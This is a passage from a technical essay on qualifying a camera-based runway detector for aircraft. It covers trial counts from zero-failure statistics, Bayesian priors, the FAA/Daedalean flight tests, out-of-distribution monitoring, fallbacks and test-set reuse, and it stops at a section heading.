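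Aviation offers some precedent. Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* describes certification by analysis, in which virtual assessments replace some physical tests. DLR expects this to help new technology mature sooner.

The comparison with a trained model is imperfect. An engineer who calculates the load on a wing can usually expect a small error in the inputs to cause a small error in the result, and can add a margin to cover it. That assumption isn't safe for an image classifier. In Cidon and colleagues' experiments, switching photo software changed some of a classifier's answers. A test that uses a nearly correct renderer may therefore still give the wrong answer in many individual cases.

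The more serious objection is that developers can make the same modelling mistake in training and in testing. If the renderer omits flare from both sets, the detector never learns to cope with it, and testing won't reveal the problem. Adding a second renderer helps if its mistakes are different, but often they are the same. None of the three satellite map services behind LARD 2.0 can show clouds, so even perfect agreement among them would not be evidence about cloudy approaches.

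The danger and rarity arguments justify running simulated tests, but they don't resolve this objection, because nobody can check the simulator in the conditions where real tests are hardest. A failure in a rendered 30° bank is worth investigating, but a success should lower the estimated failure rate only as far as real evidence supports the renderer in similar conditions.

Engineers can often get some of that evidence safely. They could take photographs at banks of 5°, 10° and 15° from a comfortable height, render the same views, and check whether the two agree less as the bank increases. If the agreement stays steady, a simulated result at 20° deserves some weight, and one at 30° deserves less. How much less is a matter of judgement, so the qualification report should list the simulated results at 30° separately rather than average them into the measured failure rate.

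## How many field trials are enough, and in what order?

Simulated tests can supplement real flight tests but not replace them. The number of approaches needed depends mainly on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose that each trial is one complete approach and that the detector fails on a fraction p of approaches. If the approaches are independent, the probability that n in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the failure rate is below p with confidence C, engineers need so many trials that a detector failing at exactly that rate would probably have been caught:

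(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a system must complete 299 approaches without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, it must complete 2,995. The number required for a small limit p is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

The 95% is how often the test would catch a detector that fails on 1% of approaches. Such a detector would get through 299 approaches without a failure about 5 times in 100. The chance that this particular detector is good enough also depends on what engineers knew about it beforehand, so passing the test doesn't mean that chance is 95%.

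A detector has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One that fails on only 0.1% of approaches still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer but longer:

| Failures allowed | Approaches needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a detector with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

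Engineers have to choose the row before the first flight. If they plan 299 approaches, see one failure and then extend the campaign to 473, the risk of accepting a detector with a 1% failure rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

They also can't repair the detector after a failure and continue the same count, because the repaired detector is a different one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure.

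### Why a frame is not a trial

Frames from the same approach are too alike to be independent. A camera that takes six frames a second records 300 frames in a 50-second approach, so 100 approaches give 30,000 frames. If the detector failed on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate per frame would be 0.01% only if the frames were independent.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two frames from the same approach, and m the number of frames in each approach. The variance of the measured failure rate is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent frames. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 150.5, and

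30,000 / 150.5 ≈ 199

So the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 199 independent ones, and the limit is 1.5% instead of 0.01%. A faster camera would hardly help, because with this correlation even a million frames from each approach would be equivalent to only 200 independent frames in total.

Using 199 in the zero-failure formula is an approximation, because the correction describes the variance of an average. Counting approaches is safer. A hundred approaches without a failure put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate per approach. This rate is also more useful, because one long failure on a single approach can matter more than scattered failures across many.

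*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports the correlation for a camera-based landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and tested with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The errors in five of the quantities that the system's neural network estimates stayed correlated for about 3 seconds, or roughly 19 frames. On that basis, a 50-second approach contains about 16 independent frames, and 100 approaches contain about 1,600.

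That is eight times as many as 199, but the 3-second figure excludes any offset that lasts for a whole approach, because the calculation subtracts each approach's own average error. The figure measures how quickly the error fluctuates, not how much the frames of one approach have in common.

The same report calculates how precisely the network's average error could be estimated from a million test images. Collecting that many takes 46 hours of flying at six frames a second, and labelling them takes 20 people about six weeks. The calculation treats the images as independent. With a 3-second correlation, they would be equivalent to only about 53,000 independent images, and the margin of error would be more than four times as wide. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete analysis should account for the correlation.

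### When service differs from the trials

If the mix of conditions in service differs from the mix in the trials but the failure rate within each condition stays the same, engineers can still calculate a limit. As before, condition c has a share p(c) in testing and q(c) in service. Let f(c) be the failure rate in that condition. If no condition is more than k times as frequent in service as in the trials, then

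service failure rate = Σ q(c) f(c) ≤ k Σ p(c) f(c) = k × trial failure rate

Suppose the detector completes 299 approaches without a failure, 5% of them in low sun, and then goes into service with the airline from the earlier illustration, where 30% of approaches are in low sun. That share is six times as large, so in the worst case the limit rises from 1% to 6%. For example, a detector that fails on 20% of low-sun approaches and never in clear light would have a failure rate of 1% in the trials and 6% in service.

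If half of the trial approaches had a low sun, k would be 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 and the limit would be 1.4%. With trials split evenly between two conditions, k can't exceed 2 on any route, and with eight conditions it can't exceed 8. A developer who knows the airline's routes gets the tightest limit by matching the mix of conditions on those routes. One who expects to sell to many airlines may prefer an even split, which gives a looser limit that still holds if the routes change.

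If a condition is missing from the trials, the ratio is infinite and the trials set no limit on the failure rate in that condition. If 2% of landings are on snow and no trial was on snow, the detector might fail on every snow landing, so engineers have to add two percentage points to the failure rate the trials showed for the other conditions.

The calculation is also invalid if the failure rates within the conditions change, as they did with the new lens. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability always refers to a product in a particular environment. In 1993 they knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could describe how demanding an environment was. The factor k covers the easier case, where engineers can list the conditions and only their frequencies differ.

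### Why trials cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical equipment in airliners. Even if a piece of equipment just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft carrying it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

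In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system's reliability. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Demonstrating that failure rate at 95% confidence would require about three times as long with no failures.

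Repairing faults during testing doesn't shorten it enough. In data that Butler and Finelli used, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In their data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the mean time to failure only 3.7 times as long.

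Both papers are about conventional software, but the testing argument also applies to neural networks because it treats the system as a black box and uses only the number of failures.

The same calculation applies to road vehicles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, and Lin and colleagues put the distance needed to show differences in severe outcomes at hundreds of millions of miles. The zero-failure formula gives a similar answer. A car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it causes fewer than one per 100 million miles, which is roughly the average for American drivers. Lin and colleagues mention an analysis of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Even with no deaths, that distance could only rule out death rates above about 42 per 100 million miles.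 Less severe crashes are more frequent, so engineers can learn much more about them from the same miles.

Separate tests of two redundant detectors can show how often both will fail together only if their failures are independent. If each fails on 0.1% of approaches, independent failures would coincide on one approach in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. Suppose each detector fails only when the sun is low, on 2% of those approaches, and 5% of all approaches have a low sun. Each still fails on 0.1% of all approaches, but even if the failures are independent within low-sun approaches, both detectors fail together on 20 approaches in a million.

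Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that other writers credited them with a fixed limit on what tests can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford. They also noted that faster computers had made it feasible to run very large numbers of simulated tests. With so many tests, the main doubt shifts from the sample size to whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that judges the results is correct. For the runway detector, such an error could be a wrong set of runway coordinates.

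According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. But another part of the standard states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Adding evidence from before the trials

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything engineers knew before the first flight. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this wastes useful knowledge, since a sound design can give good reason to expect safety before any road test.

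Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. Engineers express it as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update the prior with the trial results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out, an assessor may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand", but many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the prior among these that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

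In the simplest case, engineers are confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and want to show that it is at most a larger value p. The worst prior puts all of θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p, where a bad detector is most likely to get through the trials unnoticed. After n trials without a failure, the confidence is

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table applies this to the runway detector, with p = 1%, ε = 0.1% and a target confidence of 95%.

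| Prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1% | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

A prior confidence of 80% reduces the number of approaches required from 299 to 173. At 50%, the conservative method requires more approaches than the ordinary formula. At 95%, engineers could make the claim without flying any approaches, so the claim would depend entirely on how they arrived at the 95%.

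*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. That is plausible for moderate failure-rate limits, but for very low ones, a prior confidence of 90% cuts the required testing by only about three-quarters. In Butler and Finelli's example, the requirement would fall from 30 billion failure-free hours to about 7.5 billion, which is still infeasible.

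Besides the prior, the method assumes that the trials are independent, have the same failure probability each time, and come from the conditions of use. It also assumes that engineers don't count the same evidence twice, for instance by basing the prior on simulated results that they later combine with the trials.

### Carrying evidence over to new conditions

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to a self-driving car that has operated safely in autumn and winter and will now operate in spring and summer. In such cases, developers often either reuse all the old evidence or discard all of it. The extended method gives the old evidence partial weight, based on how confident the assessor is that the new seasons are no worse than the old ones.

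In the paper's example, that confidence is 90%, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of the total in the new season and 14% in the old one. The assessor is also 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most one in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to show that the new season's rate is at most one in 1,000. The paper reports that after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, confidence in the one-in-1,000 limit is 84.4% without old evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season. It estimates that those 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones.

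These confidence figures look too high for a worst case. With no old evidence, the formula above gives 82.7%. With the 1,000 old scenarios, the following prior meets every condition that the paper states, yet gives a confidence of only about 85%:

| Weight | Failure rate, old season | Failure rate, new season |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 |
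| 10% | 0 | just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | certain failure | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row is absurd, since a car that always failed in winter would not have a clean record, but the stated conditions don't exclude it. The published calculation may use a further assumption that isn't in the short paper. Until someone settles this, the exchange rate of 1,000 for 120 is best read as an illustration of how heavily a cautious assessor would discount old evidence.

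The method also works better in one direction than the other, since safe driving in winter is some evidence of safety in summer, but safe driving in summer is much weaker evidence of safety in winter. The method assumes that the car stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### From replay to limited release

Developers usually work up to full operation in stages. Each one makes the test more realistic, and also makes a failure more expensive.

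| Stage | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded flights | Real images, which engineers can rerun after every update | The speed of the onboard computer, and any effect of the detector on the flight |
| Hardware-in-the-loop, with the real computer fed recorded or simulated signals | Timing, memory and connections, and simulated feedback | The real lens in real weather |
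| Shadow mode, in which the system runs in flight but controls nothing | Current conditions at their natural frequency | The effect of the detector's errors on its next images |
| Supervised trials, with a pilot ready to take over | Real feedback | What would have happened without the pilot |
| Limited release | Ordinary crews, routes and maintenance | Conditions outside the release |

Replay comes first because it is cheap and safe. It is also the quickest way to check whether an update has broken anything.

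Hardware-in-the-loop tests then check the converted model, because a detector that is correct on every recorded image can still respond too late. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the model is moved to the onboard computer.

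Shadow mode is the most practical way to run as many trials as the zero-failure formula requires. If 20 airliners each make six landings a day with the detector running, they complete the required 2,995 approaches in 25 days. These approaches are not fully independent, because the same aircraft keep returning to the same airports, and they cover only one season. Engineers also need to know the aircraft's true position on each approach, for example from satellite navigation, to tell whether the detector was right.

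In shadow mode the pilot or the existing autopilot keeps the aircraft on course, so the feedback that turned a 2 m error into 4 m in the earlier example cannot occur. A developer should therefore treat shadow approaches as earlier evidence from a related context rather than add them to the supervised approaches in the formula.

In supervised trials, a good safety pilot prevents the failures that engineers want to count. If the pilot takes over on 5 of 299 approaches, some of those five might have ended well without help. The cautious choice is to count each takeover as a failure unless a simulation of the rest of that approach shows convincingly that the system would have recovered.

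Takeovers are more frequent than accidents, so a developer can use them to track its own progress, but they are much less reliable for comparing companies. Zhao and colleagues studied how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars during 51 months of public road testing. Their models allowed for reliability improving over time, because Waymo kept updating the software. Lin and colleagues explain that the takeover reports California collected depended on each company's routes, vehicles and testing strategy as well as on the quality of its system. A developer can avoid part of this problem by setting the routes and the rules for taking over before the trials begin.

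A limited release might allow the runway detector at ten airports, in daylight, as an aid to a pilot who remains in control. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could have less strict requirements when they first enter service. They regarded this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and preferred it to claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

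### The FAA and Daedalean flight tests

Daedalean demonstrated its landing system to the FAA on 31 March 2021, on two flights along Florida's Atlantic coast. A Cessna 182 carried a 12.3-megapixel camera under its right wing. The system displayed its guidance on a tablet and a cockpit display while a human pilot flew, so these were tests without control authority. Two FAA staff were invited on board to check whether the system outlined the correct runway, how far away it first detected the runway, and whether it later lost track of it.

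The design covered approaches from 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) before the runway, in daylight, with the sun more than 5° above the horizon. The runways included two at Vero Beach that were not in the network's training data.

| Flight and runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Results in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway during sharp turns |
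| 1: Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Good on two, no guidance on two |
| 1: Melbourne 9L | 4 | Final landing | Good on a steep 8° descent |
| 2: Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Good despite severe sun glare |
| 2: Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Found the runway from 1.4 nautical miles at first, and later from just over 1 as the light faded |
| 2: Melbourne 9L | 4 | Final landing | Did not find the runway in low light |

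On the first approach, the system detected the runway at about 1.9 nautical miles, and its guidance stayed within 0.3° of the satellite-navigation track for most of the descent. That track was the only reference available and had an assumed uncertainty of 10 m, so the tests couldn't measure the system's accuracy more finely than that.

The failures had several causes:

- The onboard computer was too slow and could search the whole image for runways only every 1.4 seconds. In sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds.
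- On the two Vero Beach approaches without guidance, a parallel runway came into view first. The system recognised that its estimates were too uncertain and displayed nothing.
- On some approaches, the database had the wrong runway width, so the calculated height and distance were wrong. The angles were still right, because they don't depend on the width.
- Between airports, the system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway.

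FAA pilots also reported that, in the evening, the system failed to detect a runway they could see themselves. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, which made its images darker than the pilots' view. The final landing was well outside the intended conditions, so the failure there doesn't contradict the design, but it shows that a camera can limit a system more than its designers' list of conditions might suggest.

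The most serious failures appear only in the appendix. On two approaches of the second flight, the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave the pilot wrong guidance. The software that should reject unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched off that day. Balduzzi and colleagues say the current version easily recognises the situation and displays no guidance. But they tuned it on false detections collected in flight and measured its performance on the same collection, so new flights would be a fairer test.

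The records are inconsistent about the number of approaches. The summary gives 18, which matches the table without the two final landings. The appendix plots 20, with 11 on the first flight and 9 on the second, but the main text implies the reverse. The appendix also places all 9 of the second flight's approaches at Vero Beach, so it is unclear at which airport the wrong guidance occurred.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. Their evidence that they understood the failures is stronger than their evidence that the system performed well. Wrong guidance on 2 of 20 approaches would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 32%, and even 20 flawless approaches would have been consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. The pilots also flew some approaches to provoke failures, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary use.

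The day was productive as a search for faults, but cheaper tests could have found several of them earlier. A hardware-in-the-loop test would probably have exposed the slow computer, and checking the database against a survey would have caught the wrong runway widths. The problems with the parallel runway and the river are harder to anticipate, which is a good reason to fly before the design is final.

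### Military trials

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones. Advanced technology can protect a crew from the enemy even if it is more likely to fail, so the armed forces have to weigh the risk of failure against the risk from the enemy.

An enemy also undermines the limit based on k because, unlike the weather, an enemy seeks out the conditions in which a detector fails. An enemy who discovers that netting hides a missile launcher will put netting on every launcher. If 1% of the targets in the trials had netting, k is then 100, and 299 trials without a failure provide no useful limit.

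The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires realistic testing and calls for weapons to work as intended against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. It also requires new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI throughout defence, not just in weapons, and treats testing as part of managing a system over its whole life. Software that sorts cloudy pictures on a military satellite would therefore come under JSP 936 but not Directive 3000.09.

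Neither document prescribes a number of trials. A project team still has to choose the failure limit, the confidence level, and the countermeasures the opposing side may use in the tests.

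## What can be done about the gap that remains in service?

However many trials the runway detector passes, it will eventually receive images unlike those in its design data. Software on the aircraft can recognise some of these images and withhold the guidance. Engineers on the ground can look for gradual changes across the fleet and use the recordings to correct the detector.

### Checking the conditions

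The simplest check compares measured conditions with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). Satellite navigation gives the distance to the runway and the angle from the centreline, motion sensors give the bank, and a clock and solar tables give the position of the sun. If the aircraft is 3.4° from the centreline and the limit is 3°, the system displays nothing. The check takes a few comparisons per frame, and engineers can test it like ordinary software.

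The check depends on accurate measurements. At 280 m from the threshold, 3° off the centreline is about 15 m to the side, so a position error of 10 m could hide a large violation or produce a false one. At 6,000 m, the same error changes the angle by only 0.1°. Some conditions, such as dirt on the lens, have no sensor to measure them, and others, such as a new type of lens, are not on the list. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees no longer hold once a system leaves its ODD, and that recognising when this happens is difficult in complex environments.

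### Checking one image

Out-of-distribution detection compares the input itself with the design data. One common method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from an average, allowing for the usual variation in each direction. For the runway detector, it would work as follows:

1. Engineers run the training images through the detector and save the embedding of each from one of the network's last layers. Suppose each embedding has 256 numbers.
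2. They calculate the average embedding μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.
3. In flight, the software takes the embedding z of each new image and computes

   d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

4. If d exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm. Engineers set the threshold on design images that they kept out of training, for example so that 1% of them exceed it.

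The calculation adds little computing because the detector has already produced the embedding. It takes about 66,000 multiplications per image, while a network such as ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion to classify one small picture. The matrix takes up about 130 kB at 16 bits per number. Some other methods need far more memory or computing. Comparing each image with 100,000 stored embeddings would need about 51 MB, ten times the limit for the whole network on Φ-Sat-1. Running five separately trained detectors to see whether they disagree takes five times the computing of running one.

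A false-alarm rate of 1% per image is too high for a camera that takes six frames a second, because an 80-second approach has 480 frames and almost five of them would trigger an alarm on average. Engineers can require the distance to stay above the threshold for two seconds before raising an alarm, then measure how many ordinary approaches still trigger one. They have to count approaches rather than frames because neighbouring frames tend to exceed the threshold together.

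The next table shows invented results for 10,000 approaches. The check raises an alarm on 90% of approaches with an unfamiliar view and on 2% of the others.

| View | Approaches | Alarms | Detector failures | Failures with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 90 | 30 | 27 |
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 198 | 50 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 288 | 80 | 28 |

The check finds nearly all the unfamiliar views but only 28 of the 80 failures, and about nine out of ten alarms occur when the detector is working correctly. A lower threshold would catch more failures but also cause more false alarms.

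The 90% also depends on which unfamiliar images the engineers used to test the check. Snow-covered airports may be easy to recognise as unfamiliar, and slight lens flare much harder. Engineers can't measure the miss rate for kinds of image they haven't thought of.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

An unusual image does not necessarily cause an error, because much of what makes it unusual may have no effect on the prediction. For example, a bright purple hangar beside the runway could move the image's embedding far from the average. If the effects of that change cancel out when the detector's last layer multiplies the embedding by its fixed weights, the predicted box stays the same.

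Errors on ordinary-looking images have several causes. The network may give two different things similar embeddings, so the distance is small for both. When Daedalean's landing system mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, the river's embedding was probably close to those of real runways. Hodge and colleagues describe another cause, in which a model fails to learn a particular traffic sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. The sign is in the training data, so comparing an image of it with those data may reveal nothing unusual.

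The error can also come from outside the network, as when Daedalean's database had the wrong runway width. No check on the image would reveal this, but a comparison with satellite navigation might.

### Checking a batch

Some changes are too small to see in one image but clear in an average over hundreds. Suppose engineers record image sharpness once per approach, and dirt lowers the average by 0.3 standard deviations. Ordinary approaches differ by more than that, so no single approach looks wrong. The average over 400 independent approaches has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the drop is six standard errors. A fleet of 20 aircraft making six landings a day each would make that many approaches in under four days.

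But a fleet average can hide a problem on one aircraft. If sharpness on that aircraft falls by one standard deviation, the fleet average falls by only 0.05, about as much as it varies by chance. The aircraft's own average over 36 approaches, or six days, would show the change clearly. Engineers should therefore monitor each aircraft as well as the fleet, and compare the results with the design data. If they compared each week only with the week before, they would miss dirt that builds up slowly.

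The detector's outputs are also worth monitoring in batches. If a mechanic refits the camera one degree off, normal variation in the aircraft's heading would hide the error on a single approach, but the runway's average position in the image would shift over many approaches.

Monitoring many quantities produces false alarms by chance. With 20 aircraft and eight quantities, engineers make 160 comparisons a week. If they investigated every difference significant at the usual 5% level, they would have about eight false alarms a week. Investigating only differences of at least three standard errors reduces this to about one a fortnight. Some genuine drift will also be harmless, such as grass changing colour in autumn.

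### Do guarantees survive a change in the data?

A developer might try to guarantee the detector's accuracy through selective prediction, which lets it answer only when its confidence is high. The developer uses labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold above which the detector meets a target precision, the share of its answers that are correct. This lowers coverage, the share of cases the detector answers.

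*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples such a guarantee requires. Suppose the target is 90% precision, so at most 10% of the system's answers may be wrong, and 5% are wrong. For an 80% chance of proving that the system meets the target, engineers need 179 answered examples. If they want separate guarantees for 50 groups, such as 50 airports, they need 450 for each group. If 9% of the answers are wrong, close to the limit, they need 13,407 for each group.

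These numbers are for data that stay the same. The study also tested data that change, using short written requests that a model had to sort by purpose. In one set of tests, the researchers raised to 30% the share of requests that fitted none of the model's categories (a label shift). In another, they turned some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests (a concept shift).

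| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no category | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweight with the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweight with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident, correct answers become wrong | Set a new threshold with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
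| 10% of confident, correct answers become wrong | Set a new threshold with new labels | No guarantee possible | 0% |

Reweighting restored the target precision when the researchers knew the new mix, but the model then answered fewer than half of the requests. With an estimated mix, precision stayed below the target. An airline can calculate how often the sun will be low, so it is in a better position than a developer who has to estimate the mix from the inputs.

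Reweighting could not help with the concept shift because the inputs had not changed. Only new labels could reveal the errors, and they did so slowly. When 2.5% of the confident, correct answers became wrong, a monitor that received labels for 5% of the traffic detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Detection is hard because a change of that size adds at most 25 errors to every 1,000 labelled answers, and the monitor has to distinguish them from the errors that were already there.

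These tests used text, so their percentages do not apply to a runway camera. Monitoring the camera still requires labels, because a check that uses only inputs cannot detect a change in the right answers.

### Checking fresh samples

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports a similar weakness in power grids and tests a remedy. Grid operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every line takes too long to repeat constantly, so operators use a quick approximation to score the danger of each possible outage and skip the full calculation where the score is low.

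Manoharan chose the cut-off score from past data so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. When the load on the grid rose, the cut-off still worked on one of three test grids, but on the other two, 50–86% of the skipped outages would cause an overload because the same score now meant a greater danger. Adjusting the cut-off as results came in helped only partly. On the largest grid under stress, the approximation predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that did cause one, and no cut-off can separate dangerous outages from safe ones if they have the same score.

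The remedy is to test a fresh random sample of outages each time the operator makes a decision. The software runs the full calculation on the sample, then picks the highest cut-off for which the sample supports the 15% limit with 90% confidence. It also runs the full calculation on every outage above the cut-off. In the simplest case, 15 sampled outages without an overload are enough, by the same zero-failure formula used for field trials. Across the three grids, the method avoided 29–75% of the full calculations, and at most 1.2% of the skipped outages on any grid would have caused an overload.

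The guarantee holds however poor the approximation is, but a poor one means running more of the full calculations. In one test, a new controller that minimised generating costs pushed the grid into more dangerous states and raised the share of outages causing overloads from 30% to 61%. The method kept that share to 4.3% among the outages it skipped, but had to run 84% of the full calculations.

A grid operator can compute the right answer in milliseconds, but nobody can do that for a photograph of a runway. The nearest equivalent is to choose approaches at random and check the detector's output afterwards against satellite navigation or human labels. This comes too late to protect the approach in progress, but it can show whether last month's failure rate was acceptable. It also takes far more samples, because an aircraft system needs a much stricter limit than 15%. Even if no failures occurred,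 checking a limit of 0.1% would take the fleet of 20 aircraft 25 days each time, as in shadow mode.

### What happens when a check fires

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller runs under a monitor. If the monitor detects unsafe behaviour, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over.

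For the runway detector, the fallback could be another navigation system, the pilot or a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The right choice depends on the time left. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 350 m in the five seconds that a pilot might need to take over. An alarm at 3,000 m leaves plenty of time for that, but one at 600 m leaves less than five seconds before the aircraft reaches 280 m, where the detector's range ends, so a go-around may be safer. The fallback should also work in the conditions that caused the alarm. If low sun caused it, for example, a second camera beside the first would face the same sun, and the pilot might too.

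False alarms limit how cautious the system can be. If 2% of ordinary approaches trigger an alarm, a fleet making 120 landings a day has two or three unnecessary handovers daily. Crews may start to ignore the alarms, and unnecessary go-arounds carry their own risks.

A company can also restrict the whole fleet. In a June 2026 recall report published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo described problems with its driverless cars around construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving, in effect shrinking the ODD, until engineers could find and address the causes.

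### From recordings to a new version

The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* gives two purposes for recording data in service: to monitor safety continuously and to help investigate incidents and accidents. Keeping everything is rarely practical. At six uncompressed colour frames a second, one 80-second approach takes up about 1.5 GB, and the fleet would produce about 180 GB a day. The aircraft could keep the frames around each alarm and each pilot takeover, plus a random sample of ordinary approaches. The random sample matters because 52 of the 80 failures in the invented table above caused no alarm.

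Engineers then look for the cause of each failure, because retraining cannot fix a wrong runway width or a loose camera. If the cause is a lack of suitable images, they label the recordings, collect more of the same kind and retrain. They also update the ODD and the data requirement if the failure reveals a missing condition.

The retrained detector needs to be qualified again, and the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so a version that performs better on wet runways may do worse in haze. Engineers should run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every image that only the old version got right. They should then repeat the tests on the onboard computer and release the new version in stages.

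EASA's 2024 guidance covers only frozen models, so it excludes a detector that keeps learning on the aircraft. This is because EASA defines learning assurance as the planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that work would never be finished if the model kept learning after approval. Without labels, the model would also have to learn from its own answers or rely on another system that may also be wrong.

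### When a test set wears out

Each round of correction makes the test set less trustworthy, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose engineers produce 20 versions of the detector, all of which would fail on 8% of low-sun images in service. On a test set with 1,000 such images, the measured failure rates would vary by chance with a standard error of about 0.86 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates would average about 6.4%, even though no version is better than the others. Versions of the same detector make similar mistakes, so the lowest rate would actually be closer to 8%.

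The test set becomes even less reliable if engineers look at the failed images. If they see that many of the 80 failures involve wet runways at two airports, they will collect similar images and retrain until those cases pass. The measured failure rate might fall to 1%, but a new sample of 1,000 low-sun images would still contain kinds of failure absent from the first sample. The old test set would then mainly measure whether the engineers had fixed the faults it revealed.

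One solution is to keep two test sets. Engineers can inspect the first as often as they like. They keep the second sealed, use it only for release decisions, and learn whether a version passed but not which images it failed on. They can then set a maximum number of attempts in advance and adjust the test for it. If they allow five attempts to show a failure rate below 1%, they divide the permitted 5% risk of a wrong pass by five, which raises the number of failure-free approaches needed from 299 to 459. The developer needs a new sealed set once anyone has examined the failures or the attempts have run out. The random sample of service recordings is a good source for this set and also reflects current conditions.

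### Agreeing changes in advance

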